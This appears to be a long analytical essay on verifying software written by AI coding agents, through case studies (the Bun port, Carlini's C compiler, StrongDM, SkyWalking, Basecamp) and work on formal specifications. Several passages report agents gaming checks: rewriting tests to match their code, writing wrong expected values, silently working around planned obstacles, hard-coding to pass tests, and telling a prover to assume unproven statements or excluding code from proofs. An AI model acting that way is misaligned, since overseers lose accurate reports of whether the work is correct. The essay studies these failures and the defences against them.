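In the interview, Krieger also suggests using production data as a guide when tests are thin. At Instagram, his team built a program called MonkeyType that recorded the types of data each Python function received in real use and added that information to the code. Agents porting a program could use similar records, which would include many situations that no test author had imagined. The records would also include accidental behavior, such as Bun ignoring a stray byte, and agents couldn't tell from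 them which behavior anybody wanted.

### Carlini's C compiler

Carlini asked for a new program instead of a port. In February 2026 he reported that sixteen agents had written a C compiler from scratch in Rust over two weeks. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

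Although the code was new, an unusually large number of tests for it already existed. Test suites for C compilers have been around for decades, and large open-source programs provide further tests because a working compiler should be able to build them. Carlini gathered these and wrote more tests to catch mistakes he saw the agents making. He was trying to get the "nearly perfect" verifier that he thought the agents needed.

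His test program also had to suit agents, which can't tell how long something is taking and will spend hours running tests. He therefore added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, but it varied between agents so that together they covered the whole suite.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to hand out. But the Linux kernel was a single enormous test, so all sixteen agents would hit the same bug, fix it and overwrite one another's fixes.

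Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly. For each trial, his program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, then checked whether the resulting kernel worked. If it didn't, the fault had to involve the files from the new compiler. Comparing the two compilers' outputs directly wouldn't have shown which differences mattered, because two correct compilers can turn the same file into different machine code.

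Suppose the new compiler handled eight of the files in one trial and mistranslated one of them, and the kernel failed. The program can recompile four of the eight with GCC and try again. If the kernel now works, the bad file is among those four; otherwise it is among the other four. Two more trials narrow four files to one. Another agent, starting from a different random selection, will probably find a different file and a different bug, so the two can work without interfering with each other.

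Even with GCC, agents often broke old features when they added new ones late in the project. Carlini introduced continuous integration with stricter rules to stop such commits, but he reports that new features and fixes still often broke existing features when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations.

One of those limitations shows what a strong check can miss. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The new compiler's output for that code was more than 60 kilobytes. The agents couldn't shrink it enough, so the compiler calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. On a computer with GCC installed, Linux starts and the test passes, although he had asked for a compiler with no dependencies. He noticed and disclosed this, so the deviation wasn't silent. He could also have tested for that requirement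 by removing GCC from the machine, but a person has to think of adding such a check.

Carlini had also asked for an optimizing compiler, meaning one that produces fast programs. Even with all its optimizations on, the resulting compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all of them off. Later models may well do better on both counts. This compiler passed 99% of its tests, but Carlini says it can't yet replace a real one.

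### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which Delinea has since bought, makes software that controls who can get into a company's systems. Its three-person AI team started in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's two rules are that humans must not write code or review it. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to an AI model's weights, the millions of numbers that nobody reads, and the team judges both by what they do.

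McCarthy, the company's technology chief, writes that the experiment didn't get very far until the team added tests, and that agents then began taking shortcuts. A function consisting of `return true` can pass a narrow test. In access software, for example, a test might check only that an authorized employee can open a database, and this function would pass while letting in everyone else. Agents could also get around better tests by rewriting them to match their code, because the tests were in the codebase.

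The team therefore wrote scenarios, which are stories about a user doing something from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. A language model judges the outcome. Some of StrongDM's products contain agents themselves and may behave differently each time, so the team replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

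An average like this can hide how failures are distributed. If the team runs twenty scenarios ten times each, satisfaction is 190 out of 200, or 95%, whether one scenario fails every time or ten scenarios fail once each. The first result is much worse if the failing scenario is the one in which a dismissed employee loses access. StrongDM's *The Principles* sets a stricter standard for stopping, since the agents continue until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing. But if the agents receive feedback from those scenarios on every round, the scenarios gradually become less hidden.

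To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and other services that its products connect to. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from the services' public documentation. Jay Taylor, a team member, added that they aimed for full compatibility with the popular code libraries that programs use to connect to the real services. The team could therefore check the imitations against code the agents hadn't written. With these imitations, a scenario can show how Slack would respond to a request, but the scenario's author still has to decide whether the product should have made the request.

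Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, but he found it striking that anyone would build security software this way. He also worried about McCarthy's suggestion to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month. McCarthy's account shows that a company works this way, but it has no figures for defects or satisfaction and no comparison with code that people reviewed, so outsiders have little means of judging the results.

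Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and checks whether it works. Hiding the scenarios is a reasonable defence against agents that tailor code to a test, but it does not help when the writing model and the judging model both misread the same sentence. A human tester helps partly by making different mistakes from the author.

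Chauhan, writing three months after McCarthy, concedes several of these points. The verifier may check the wrong thing, the agent may learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and an imitation service may come to behave differently from the real one. Chauhan also prefers a mixed arrangement to a rule against human review. Obvious changes go through, and risky ones wait for a person, who receives the change with proof that the bug existed and is now gone.

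Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) relays a worse experience. Dex Horthy, the co-founder of HumanLayer, ran an automated operation for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. Osmani concludes that agents should work unattended only where a check takes few resources, runs often and is hard to fake. Neither this one case nor StrongDM's own description is enough to show whether StrongDM's method works, and PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* notes that only a few companies have written publicly about going this far.

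### What replaces the reference in new software

Krieger's overnight tests depended on having an old program to run. StrongDM itself advises letting agents work uninterrupted only when the intent is complete, and gives specifications, tests and existing applications as examples. For a new product, somebody has to supply the expected behavior another way.

Measured goals are one substitute. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) describes a trial at the company Imprint in which an agent repeatedly picks up a project, reviews its progress and decides what to do next. Before starting, the agent checks for a document that states the project's goals and for a dashboard or database query that measures them. If either is missing, the agent works with the person to create it. The engineer running the trial found that this exposed parts of the goals he had kept in his head.

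Agents can use a number to check whether a project is moving in the right direction, but they can learn much less from it about which methods are acceptable. If the goal is for more customers to log in with passkeys, which replace passwords, an agent could meet it by making the password box hard to find.

Twill, a hiring marketplace with two engineers, relies on many layers of checks. The earlier version of its software, built with ready-made tools, served as a partial reference for the new one (Cate, 2026, *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*). Larger features start from a written specification, and agents have to justify any departure from it. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) lists the other checks, including about 900 files of tests that run against a real database and dozens of rules, each prompted by a bug or a near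 miss.

Twill also continually tests its automatic checks. An agent that fixes a bug must undo the fix, show that a particular test fails without it, restore the fix and record all this in the pull request. The system that merges changes then repeats the experiment. Most of the scripts that enforce Twill's own rules must also be shown to be capable of failing before anyone relies on them.

Between April and November 2026, the number of pull requests merged each month rose from 31 to 931. Urgent repairs to the live site didn't rise with it: there were eight in August, seven of them for defects, and four in November, one of them for a defect. This is encouraging, but these counts leave out defects that could wait for an ordinary release, and Twill has several of those a week. The platform also launched in August, and Cate says that real users revealed the blind spots in the checks.

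The checks take a lot of work to build. In the detailed classification from *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026), the share of pull requests devoted to safeguards grew from 12% to 36% over about six months, while the share devoted to features fell from 66% to 16%. Total volume grew 24-fold, so feature changes still rose nearly sixfold, while safeguard changes rose about 72-fold. Twill's automated testing consistently costs more than its AI.

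Twill also keeps people in the process. An owner approves database changes. Before a release, someone looks at every visual difference from the last version and at how many records an update will alter. After the release, a person signs in and clicks through the site.

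## The view that people must still understand the code

Checks test a program mostly by running it. But the person who commissions software usually also wants things that don't appear in its output. For example, they may want the next feature to be easy to add, or want somebody to be able to explain an odd rule before a colleague deletes it. Such wishes about how a program is built and why are that person's architectural intent.

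Two programs can give identical results on every test and still differ in how easy they are to change. Suppose the import page and the monthly clean-up in the shop's software both remove duplicate customers. In one version they share a single function, and in another each has its own copy. When the owner changes the rule next year, an agent working on the second version has to find both copies.

People can turn some architectural intent into checks. For instance, Bun's rulebook banned certain Rust modules, and a script can search for their names. Those who think people must still understand the code argue that most architectural intent can't be checked this way, because judging whether a change fits a program requires knowing why the program is the way it is.

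### Naur's theory of a program

The classic statement of this position is *Programming as Theory Building* by the computer scientist Naur (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program's text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

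Naur thought this knowledge goes beyond any documentation in three areas. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change nobody planned for.

The shop owner's program now keeps the newest record for each email address, and a test confirms it. Suppose she starts selling gifts, and the website stores a gift's delivery address as another record under the buyer's email. The clean-up will then delete addresses the shop needs, but every test will still pass. The program treats two records with the same email address as one person who has moved house, and someone who knew this would see the conflict as soon as she mentioned gifts.

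Naur's evidence came from two projects. In the first, a group he calls A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design and A's personal advice. Even so, several of B's main proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

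The second project was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since its design, and they relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that used the system had full documentation and guidance but regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur's explanation is that to fit a change into a program, a programmer must recognise how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could reduce this resemblance to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. He also pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck onto it, but all of them would pass a test suite.

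In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and no one can respond intelligently. He considered it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and he recommended throwing a dead program away and letting a new team solve the problem afresh.

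Two anecdotes are weak evidence for such strong claims. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods in properly controlled experiments, but he offered no such experiments to support his own view.

Naur's argument also has a gap when applied to agents. Software now recognises faces although nobody wrote down the criteria, so knowledge that people can't put into rules isn't necessarily limited to people. A language model that has read a whole repository may well detect resemblances that the documentation never mentions. But what an agent works out during a task usually lasts only as long as its context. The next agent starts from the code and whatever notes the last one left, which is roughly the position he thought hopeless.

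### Kelley's argument against the Bun port

Kelley reaches a similar conclusion from a narrower argument about tests. The case for merging a million lines that no person had read in full was that Bun's test suite would catch serious mistakes. But Sumner's team had run the same suite on every change to the Zig code, and crashes and memory leaks still reached users, as Sumner's account of the port lists at the start. A program can therefore pass the suite and still contain many bugs. Kelley asks why a suite that wasn't good enough for the old code should be good enough for the new. In his view, projects get rid of bugs mainly by giving engineers time to find them.

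He isn't a neutral judge. Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, relations between the two teams soured, and much of his post is about Sumner as a manager. He also overstates his case by calling the new code unreviewed, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner read a lot of it. However, Liu (2026) noticed that two bots had approved the pull request while the only human on its list of reviewers hadn't yet looked at it.

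Sumner's approach suggests the reply that a test suite could be poor at finding Bun's bugs and still be fairly good at finding differences between the Zig and Rust versions. To show that Bun was correct, the suite would need to cover what Bun should do in every situation. The port only has to match the Zig code's behavior, bugs included, so an old crash that survives in the Rust version is a fault in Bun but not in the port.

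Sumner also says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust translation. As an example, he prints both versions of a function that handles name collisions. They match almost line for line, including a comment about why TypeScript lets some imports collide. In Naur's terms, Bun never died, because the people who held its theory were still there and could recognise the translated code. But the comment's author introduced the explanation with "presumably", so he or she was already guessing at somebody else's reasons, and the agents copied the guess into Rust.

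The reply covers only the behaviour that the suite tests. If the two versions differ in code that no test runs, or on an input that no test supplies, both will pass. All four regressions that Sumner explains in detail got past the suite this way. In a Hacker News comment under the name Jarred, he answers a charge that the team had changed the suite to make it pass. He says that no existing test lost an assertion, and that the team added five tests to track known bugs in the port that had lacked coverage. The team did change the test of deeply nested settings files, but made it harder by raising the depth to 200,000 levels.

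A port can also lose a guarantee while nearly all of its output stays the same. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a defence of the port written partly with AI models, revisits the stray "r" that appeared after package names. Because the Zig compiler handled the colour markers first, the program could never mistake part of a name for a marker. The first Rust version lost this guarantee, but most messages presumably still looked right, and a test of one ordinary message would have passed. Someone who knew why the Zig code worked as it did could have predicted the fault without seeing an example. The team restored the guarantee with a macro that handles the markers during compilation.

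This may not matter much to a company that only runs Bun. Prisma asked how the automatically translated program behaved under Prisma's own workload, which it could find out by testing. It says it didn't try to settle whether such a program can be trusted.

Bun's maintainers also have to change the program. In a Zig forum's discussion of Kelley's post, one commenter objects that the price quoted for the port leaves out the work of turning the result into natural Rust. Sumner had postponed that work until after the release. This was probably sensible, since changing the language and the design together would have made mistakes harder to trace, but it means the port that passed the test suite in 11 days was only part of what he wanted.

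### Lattner reads the C compiler

Carlini's agents had no old program to transcribe, so they had to make the design decisions themselves. Two weeks after Carlini described the project, Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed its source code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He was impressed by much of it. The agents had settled on a conventional architecture in the first major commit, kept it coherent across the parts of the compiler, and written very good design documents. He compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

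But several design choices looked to Lattner like attempts to pass tests rather than to solve the general problem. The most serious one involved system headers, the files that come with an operating system and declare standard functions and types. Most C programs include some of them, and they are much messier than ordinary code. Lattner says the compiler apparently doesn't parse them, and instead has hard-coded definitions for what its tests need. A simple program could then fail because it uses a different definition. He concludes that the compiler won't generalise well beyond its test suite, and thinks the project's list of reported bugs confirms this.

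The compiler still achieved a lot with the shortcut. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported the compiler can build programs as large as the database Postgres.

Some of the other flaws would be hard to find by testing output. A compiler usually improves a program while it is in an intermediate representation, a structured form between the source code and the machine's instructions. Lattner found that this compiler's optimizer instead rereads assembly, the nearly finished text the compiler has already generated. The final program may be correct either way, but each processor family has its own assembly language, so a developer who wants to add an improvement may have to write it several times.

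The parser also recovers poorly from errors. When a programmer makes a typing mistake, a good compiler reports it and continues, to report other mistakes in the same run. A test suite of valid programs would never test this recovery, though people who use compilers spend much of their time with programs that aren't valid yet.

Lattner can see what the code does, but he has to infer why the agents wrote it that way. Students with the same tests and a deadline might well hard-code the same definitions. His examples come from a model released in February 2026, and newer models may do better. He still expects everyone at his company, Modular, to use agents, and he expects his engineers to understand work produced with AI as deeply as work they wrote by hand.

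### SkyWalking's expression compiler

Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old program for monitoring other software, with hundreds of installations in production. One of its maintainers used agents to replace the engine that runs users' short formulas for processing monitoring data. The formulas and their results had to stay the same. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* reports that the work changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks, compared with a conventional estimate of five to eight months.

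The maintainer at first hoped that clear specifications of inputs and outputs would be enough. But the agent, Claude, sometimes met those specifications by making unreasonable changes to the code. The code produced the expected results, but its logic clashed with the rest of the codebase, was impossible to extend, or handled only the case in the test.

Suppose a test requires the average load on two servers to be 50. A general solution adds the loads and divides by the number of servers, while a hack always divides by two. Another test with three servers would expose the hack. But if the agent writes its own correct averaging code when SkyWalking already has a function for that, adding more servers to the test won't reveal the duplication.

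Claude also sometimes wrote wrong expected values into tests, so incorrect code passed. OpenAI's Codex agent caught some of these errors. To check the results, the maintainer relied on a comparison of the old and new engines on more than 1,290 expressions, and says this gave more confidence than any human review could.

The comparison couldn't be used to judge the design, so the maintainer also reviewed how the code reached its answers. When Claude met an obstacle that conflicted with the plan, it tended to work around it without mentioning the conflict. The maintainer regularly had to stop it, revise the plan and start again. Apache SkyWalking gives no count of these workarounds, and we can't know how many the maintainer missed. The account is useful mainly because the maintainer trusted automatic comparison more than human review for one purpose, yet still found it inadequate for judging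 the design.

### Basecamp 5

37signals makes the project management tool Basecamp. David Heinemeier Hansson, the company's technology chief, created Ruby on Rails, the framework Basecamp runs on. In an August 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for DHH*, he describes the final push, starting around February, to finish Basecamp 5. The company let its designers program with agents, reasoning that they knew what features they wanted.

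Hansson says each of the resulting pull requests might briefly have seemed defensible on its own, but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system". People then had to clean up the code by hand until the design was coherent again. The product had shipped by June, when Russell (2026) interviewed Hansson about it for *On Rails*.

He doesn't give an example of the damage. Pipeline Mag's *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026), an AI-generated article, gives a hypothetical one. Two designers ask agents for notification features a week apart, and the agents put nearly identical code in two different parts of the program. Each change is small and readable, and neither pull request contains an obvious mistake. But the agent that builds a third such feature finds two incompatible patterns to copy.

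It's unclear how much the agents are to blame. The designers using them weren't responsible for protecting the architecture, and programmers asking the same agents for the same features might have noticed the pattern earlier. Hansson concludes that only a programmer can work this way on a large existing codebase without losing its architecture. He adds that human teams do the same damage, and that many great companies have awful code after thousands of people have worked on it. The agents may simply have done this damage in weeks rather than years.

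### Whether better models will make human understanding unnecessary

Hansson's conclusion is optimistic. He says that much has changed since February, and that with the models of summer 2026 he can describe a problem and let the agent decide how to solve it. He calls himself "optional" in that part of the work. He compares agents to satellite navigation, which drivers once had to watch in case it sent them into a harbour and now just follow.

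On his blog in October, Hansson (2026) argued that typing out most code by hand no longer makes economic sense. People who stop writing code can still try to understand it, and Hansson does so to varying degrees. He wrote none of the code in the latest version of Omarchy, his Linux-based operating system, by hand. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he reviewed the shape of all of it and read the critical parts line by line, but left much of the interface code unread. He also says that Basecamp and the company's email service have been surprisingly hard to speed up fully with agents.

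The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, goes further and concludes from Bun that with a verification system and proper direction, AI can keep refining a very complex program until it works. Agents could presumably repair a design in a similar way. Before the merge, Sumner ran several groups of agents to remove duplicated code and tidy up the port. If agents can do this reliably, a patch that ignores the design matters less, because another agent can rework it to fit later.

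Agents make programs easier to rewrite, so Naur's advice to discard dead programs is more practical than it must have seemed in 1985. But agents have most clearly reduced the work of producing text, which Naur thought was never the main work of changing a program. A mechanical port like Bun's also keeps the old design. Starting afresh would require somebody, or something, to work out what the design should be.

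Pipeline Mag quotes the developer Jared Smith, who objects to Hansson that a stronger model writing each pull request doesn't help if "nobody owned the aggregate". A company could make an agent responsible for the aggregate too, but it would then depend on whether the agent's judgement of what fits matches what the program's owners want, including when they ask for something new.

Naur's compiler story suggests a way to test this. Researchers could take several mature programs whose developers are still available and give agents a long series of changes that nobody had planned for. One set of agents would work alone from the repository, with time set aside for refactoring. A second set would make the same changes, but a developer who understands the program would have to approve each design. The researchers would record the effort each change took and the failures on held-out tests. The original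 developers would then judge the designs without knowing which set produced them.

If Naur is right, the agents working alone should fall behind as patches accumulate, with each later change taking more work or breaking more. If agents can replace human understanding, the two sets should stay close. The experiment would have to run for a long time because a program with a damaged design can work well until somebody needs to change it.

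Bun could provide a rougher test once its maintainers are people who never knew the Zig code. For now, its maintainers include the person who wrote the first version, so if changes to the Rust code go well, his understanding may be part of the reason.

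## The view that intent should be written as formal specifications

The shop's clean-up program treats two records with the same email address as one person who has moved house. Nobody had written that rule down, so only people who knew the program knew it. Lahiri wants such rules written in a form that a machine can check. Lahiri thinks agents make this more urgent because their code looks right even when it isn't, so its mistakes are harder to spot than a person's.

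Lahiri works at Microsoft Research, and many of the supporting results come from the same group.

### What a formal specification contains

Suppose one function in the shop's program takes the list of customer records and returns a list without duplicates. A precondition is a statement that must be true before the function runs, for example that every record has an email address and a date. A postcondition is a statement that must be true when the function finishes. For this function, the postcondition could be that the new list contains only one record from the old list for each email address, the one with the latest date.

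An invariant is a condition that stays true while the function runs. If the function handles the old records one at a time, a useful invariant is that the new list holds the newest record handled so far for each address. This is true before the first record, and handling one more record keeps it true. So it is still true after the last record, when the function has handled all the old records, and the postcondition follows.

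That argument is a small proof. In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI writes every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The proof covers every list that satisfies the precondition, but not a list with an undated record.

### Specifying a sort

Even a familiar task like sorting a list can be hard to specify. "The output is sorted" means that no item is greater than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order.

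Adding "and is a permutation of the input" rules that program out, because the output must then contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This completes the specification for plain numbers. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the only acceptable output is 1, 2, 3.

A specification that only requires the output to be a sorted permutation of the input isn't enough for customer records. Suppose a shop's program sorts its customer list by email address to bring duplicates together, then keeps the last record in each group. Ana's 2019 record comes before her 2025 record on the original list. Both have the same email address, so either order meets the specification. A stable sort, which leaves equal items in their original order, puts the 2025 record last, so the program keeps it. An unstable sort may put the 2019 record last, in which case the shop will send Ana's parcel to her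 old street.

Both sorts provably meet the two conditions, so someone has to notice that this program also needs stability and add it as a third condition. That is easy after imagining a program that fails without it.

### From tests to proofs

Lahiri accepts that a few tests may be enough, without a proof of everything, if they cover the points where people would read a request differently. A contract goes further by putting preconditions and postconditions into the program as code, so that the shop's program would stop if its new list contained the same address twice. Contracts check every real input, but only while the program runs. In a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects, postconditions that language models wrote from ordinary descriptions caught one in eight.

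A proof settles whether a program meets its specification before anybody runs it, but it needs a fuller specification. The most complete specifications allow a tool to generate the program from them. Lahiri's colleagues used AI agents to turn prose descriptions of 20 network formats into specifications of this kind, and a verified tool then generated the code that reads each format.

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the engineers who verified seL4, an operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. The post also tests whether language models can prove strong properties of part of a decompression program. Several could do it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

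De Moura (2026) makes the most ambitious case for proof in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He argues that agents can fit their code to any fixed set of tests, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". He has a stake in the matter because he created Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. According to *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he is also a vice president at AWS and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean.

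De Moura also suggests an easier way to write a specification, as a slow program that is obviously correct. For the shop, this program could compare every record with every other and drop any that has a newer one with the same address. With a million customers, that would take about a trillion comparisons, but the owner's nephew could read the program and see what it does. An agent would then write a fast version and prove that both always give the same result. This is like porting a program from a reference implementation, except that the proof covers every input.

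### Judging a specification

A good specification accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones. Lahiri calls these properties soundness and completeness. "The output is sorted" is sound but incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. "The new customer list is shorter than the old one" is unsound, because it rejects a program that correctly removes duplicates whenever the old list has none.

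People can measure soundness and completeness before any code exists, using example inputs and their correct outputs. A sound specification accepts all of these examples. To measure completeness, someone makes the outputs wrong and counts how many the specification rejects. For a sorting task with the input [3, 1, 2], the wrong outputs might be [1, 3, 2], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 3]. The specification "sorted" rejects only the first, while "sorted and a permutation of the input" rejects all three. The method resembles mutation testing, but it changes outputs instead of code.

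It exposed a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong. The task was to find the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but an empty result also satisfies that. The specification also needed to require that the result include every element found in both lists.

The examples still have to match what the user wants, so TiCoder, a system from Lahiri's group, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about them. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, each shared element should appear only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

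The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method suits people like the shop owner, who could tell at once which of Ana's two records to keep. However, TiCoder depends on the candidates behaving differently. If every candidate kept the first record, the pandas default, there would be no difference to ask her about.

### Agents as authors of checks

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write good checks for real software, using 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. An agent received each requirement in English, along with the project's code and a reference implementation. It had to produce a validation harness with scenarios that exercise the code and general checks that judge the result of any scenario.

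The researchers then ran each harness on a correct program, a program that violated the requirement because a language model had altered it, and at least one program that differed from the original only in ways the requirement allowed. A harness counted as faithful if it rejected the violating program and accepted all the others.

For instance, one function in a charting library must return a copy of a chart and leave the original unchanged. The violating version returned a copy but also altered the original. A test that checked only whether the function returned a new chart would have missed this.

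| Agent's model | Faithful harness | Missed the violation | Rejected a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 25.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 18.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.2% | 34.7% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 33.3% | 26.8% |

Some harnesses failed in both ways, so the rows add up to more than 100%. Poor scenarios explained at most 42% of any agent's failures. More often, the checks were wrong. Agents tended to treat what the reference program happened to do as part of the requirement. In the shop, such a check might require alphabetical order because the old program returned its list that way, and reject a correct program that didn't sort it.

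On 100 of the tasks, the researchers also gave the agents the violating program as the reference, while still telling them to follow the written requirement. The share of faithful harnesses fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, which usually treated its own checks as wrong when they rejected the program, the share fell from 52% to 21%. An agent that reads a colleague's faulty code before writing checks for it may therefore copy the fault into the checks.

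The violations were harder to find than ordinary bugs because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that the projects' own tests had missed. But each harness was run on only a handful of correct programs, and running it on more would probably have exposed more false alarms.

### Software that agents wrote and proved

Agents are much better at proving that code meets a specification. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that agents guided by one researcher wrote and verified down to the machine code in four weeks. For one processor family, an agent wrote the specifications and then divided the proofs among other agents, typically about six at a time.

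*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a similar effort to verify xv6, an operating system kernel, with many agents working in parallel. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, another language for proofs. Hardly anyone needs to read most of them, because Rocq checks them and they only support the main theorem, so people can concentrate on whether that theorem is the right one.

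A formal proof may cover only a small part of what people want from a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). But a library with these security properties can still return the wrong answer.

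De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that an AI agent wrote in Lean. Its central theorem is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Lean (2026) presents a later version that drops the fixed limit. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the library compresses anything, since two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The new library also had to pass zlib's existing tests, which presumably cover much of what the theorem leaves out.

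The proofs did help. For kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an agent ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory faults in the Lean code. But it found that a 156-byte archive could crash the program if its stated size was several exabytes. No theorems covered the code that read the archive's header. Another fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

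Performance is less consistent on larger projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write code and proofs for 43 repositories whose specifications people had already reviewed. The best agent fully completed 27.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI agent's success depends on having the right specification. Claude Opus 4.8 was given 500 real issues from Python projects. Without help, it resolved 85%, though about a quarter of those fixes failed a stricter audit. Asking it to write its own formal specification and prove its code against that did not really improve its results. With a correct specification, it resolved about 95%.

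Part of that gain came from information about which functions to change, but most of it remained when the comparison group had that information too. The researchers built the correct specifications using the accepted fix and its tests, so the specifications probably also contained intent missing from the bug reports. Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote for itself passed an audit. Those that failed usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but omitted the rest.

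### Wrong specifications that passed a prover

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a collection of security software for which a prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. The collection included a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely. In SSH, the two computers create their secret keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of the values. The proofs still succeeded because nobody had specified the order.

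The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, which other people had written. Two copies of the agent's program would have exchanged messages without revealing it.

The agent also found ways around the prover. When it couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After the instructions forbade this, it excluded sections of code from the proof. De Moura is right that nobody can get a sound proof checker to accept a bad step, but an agent can still change what it has to prove. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026) describes a defence for database code, in which agents must prove statements that they can't edit.

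People also write wrong specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems with specifications that people had written in Lean. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. One common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For example, "if the list has items, then the result is the largest of them" is a reasonable requirement, but "the list has items and the result is the largest of them" is impossible to meet when the list is empty.

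An agent that tries to prove a program meets an impossible requirement will get stuck, which may reveal the mistake. The mistake is easier to miss when a requirement is too weak, because the proof succeeds. Claude certified programs against 34 of the flawed specifications.

*AuXSpec* (2026) compares proof with human review on 300 problems. Of 14 errors in the specifications, human reviewers alone found nine, proof attempts found two that had passed review, and both methods found the other three. In the nine cases that only reviewers caught, a theorem had already established that the formal statement matched an executable version. The theorem held because both versions contained the same mistake.

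### Who can say that a specification is right

The main objection to formal specifications is that only the user knows what they should contain. Lahiri accepts this and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. A prover can find contradictions between requirements, and Ye and colleagues used this method to correct several errors that manual review had missed. But a prover cannot show whether the user wants "keep the oldest record" or "keep the newest", because both are equally consistent.

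Plant's *breaking provably correct leftpad* shows that the meaning of a formal specification can depend on how one ordinary word is defined. Leftpad is a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Plant used several versions that had been proved correct to pad a treble clef symbol to a length of ten. The Haskell and Lean versions added nine dashes, while the Java version added eight because Java counts that symbol as having length two. Each program met its own specification, but the proofs did not require the specifications to share a definition of "length".

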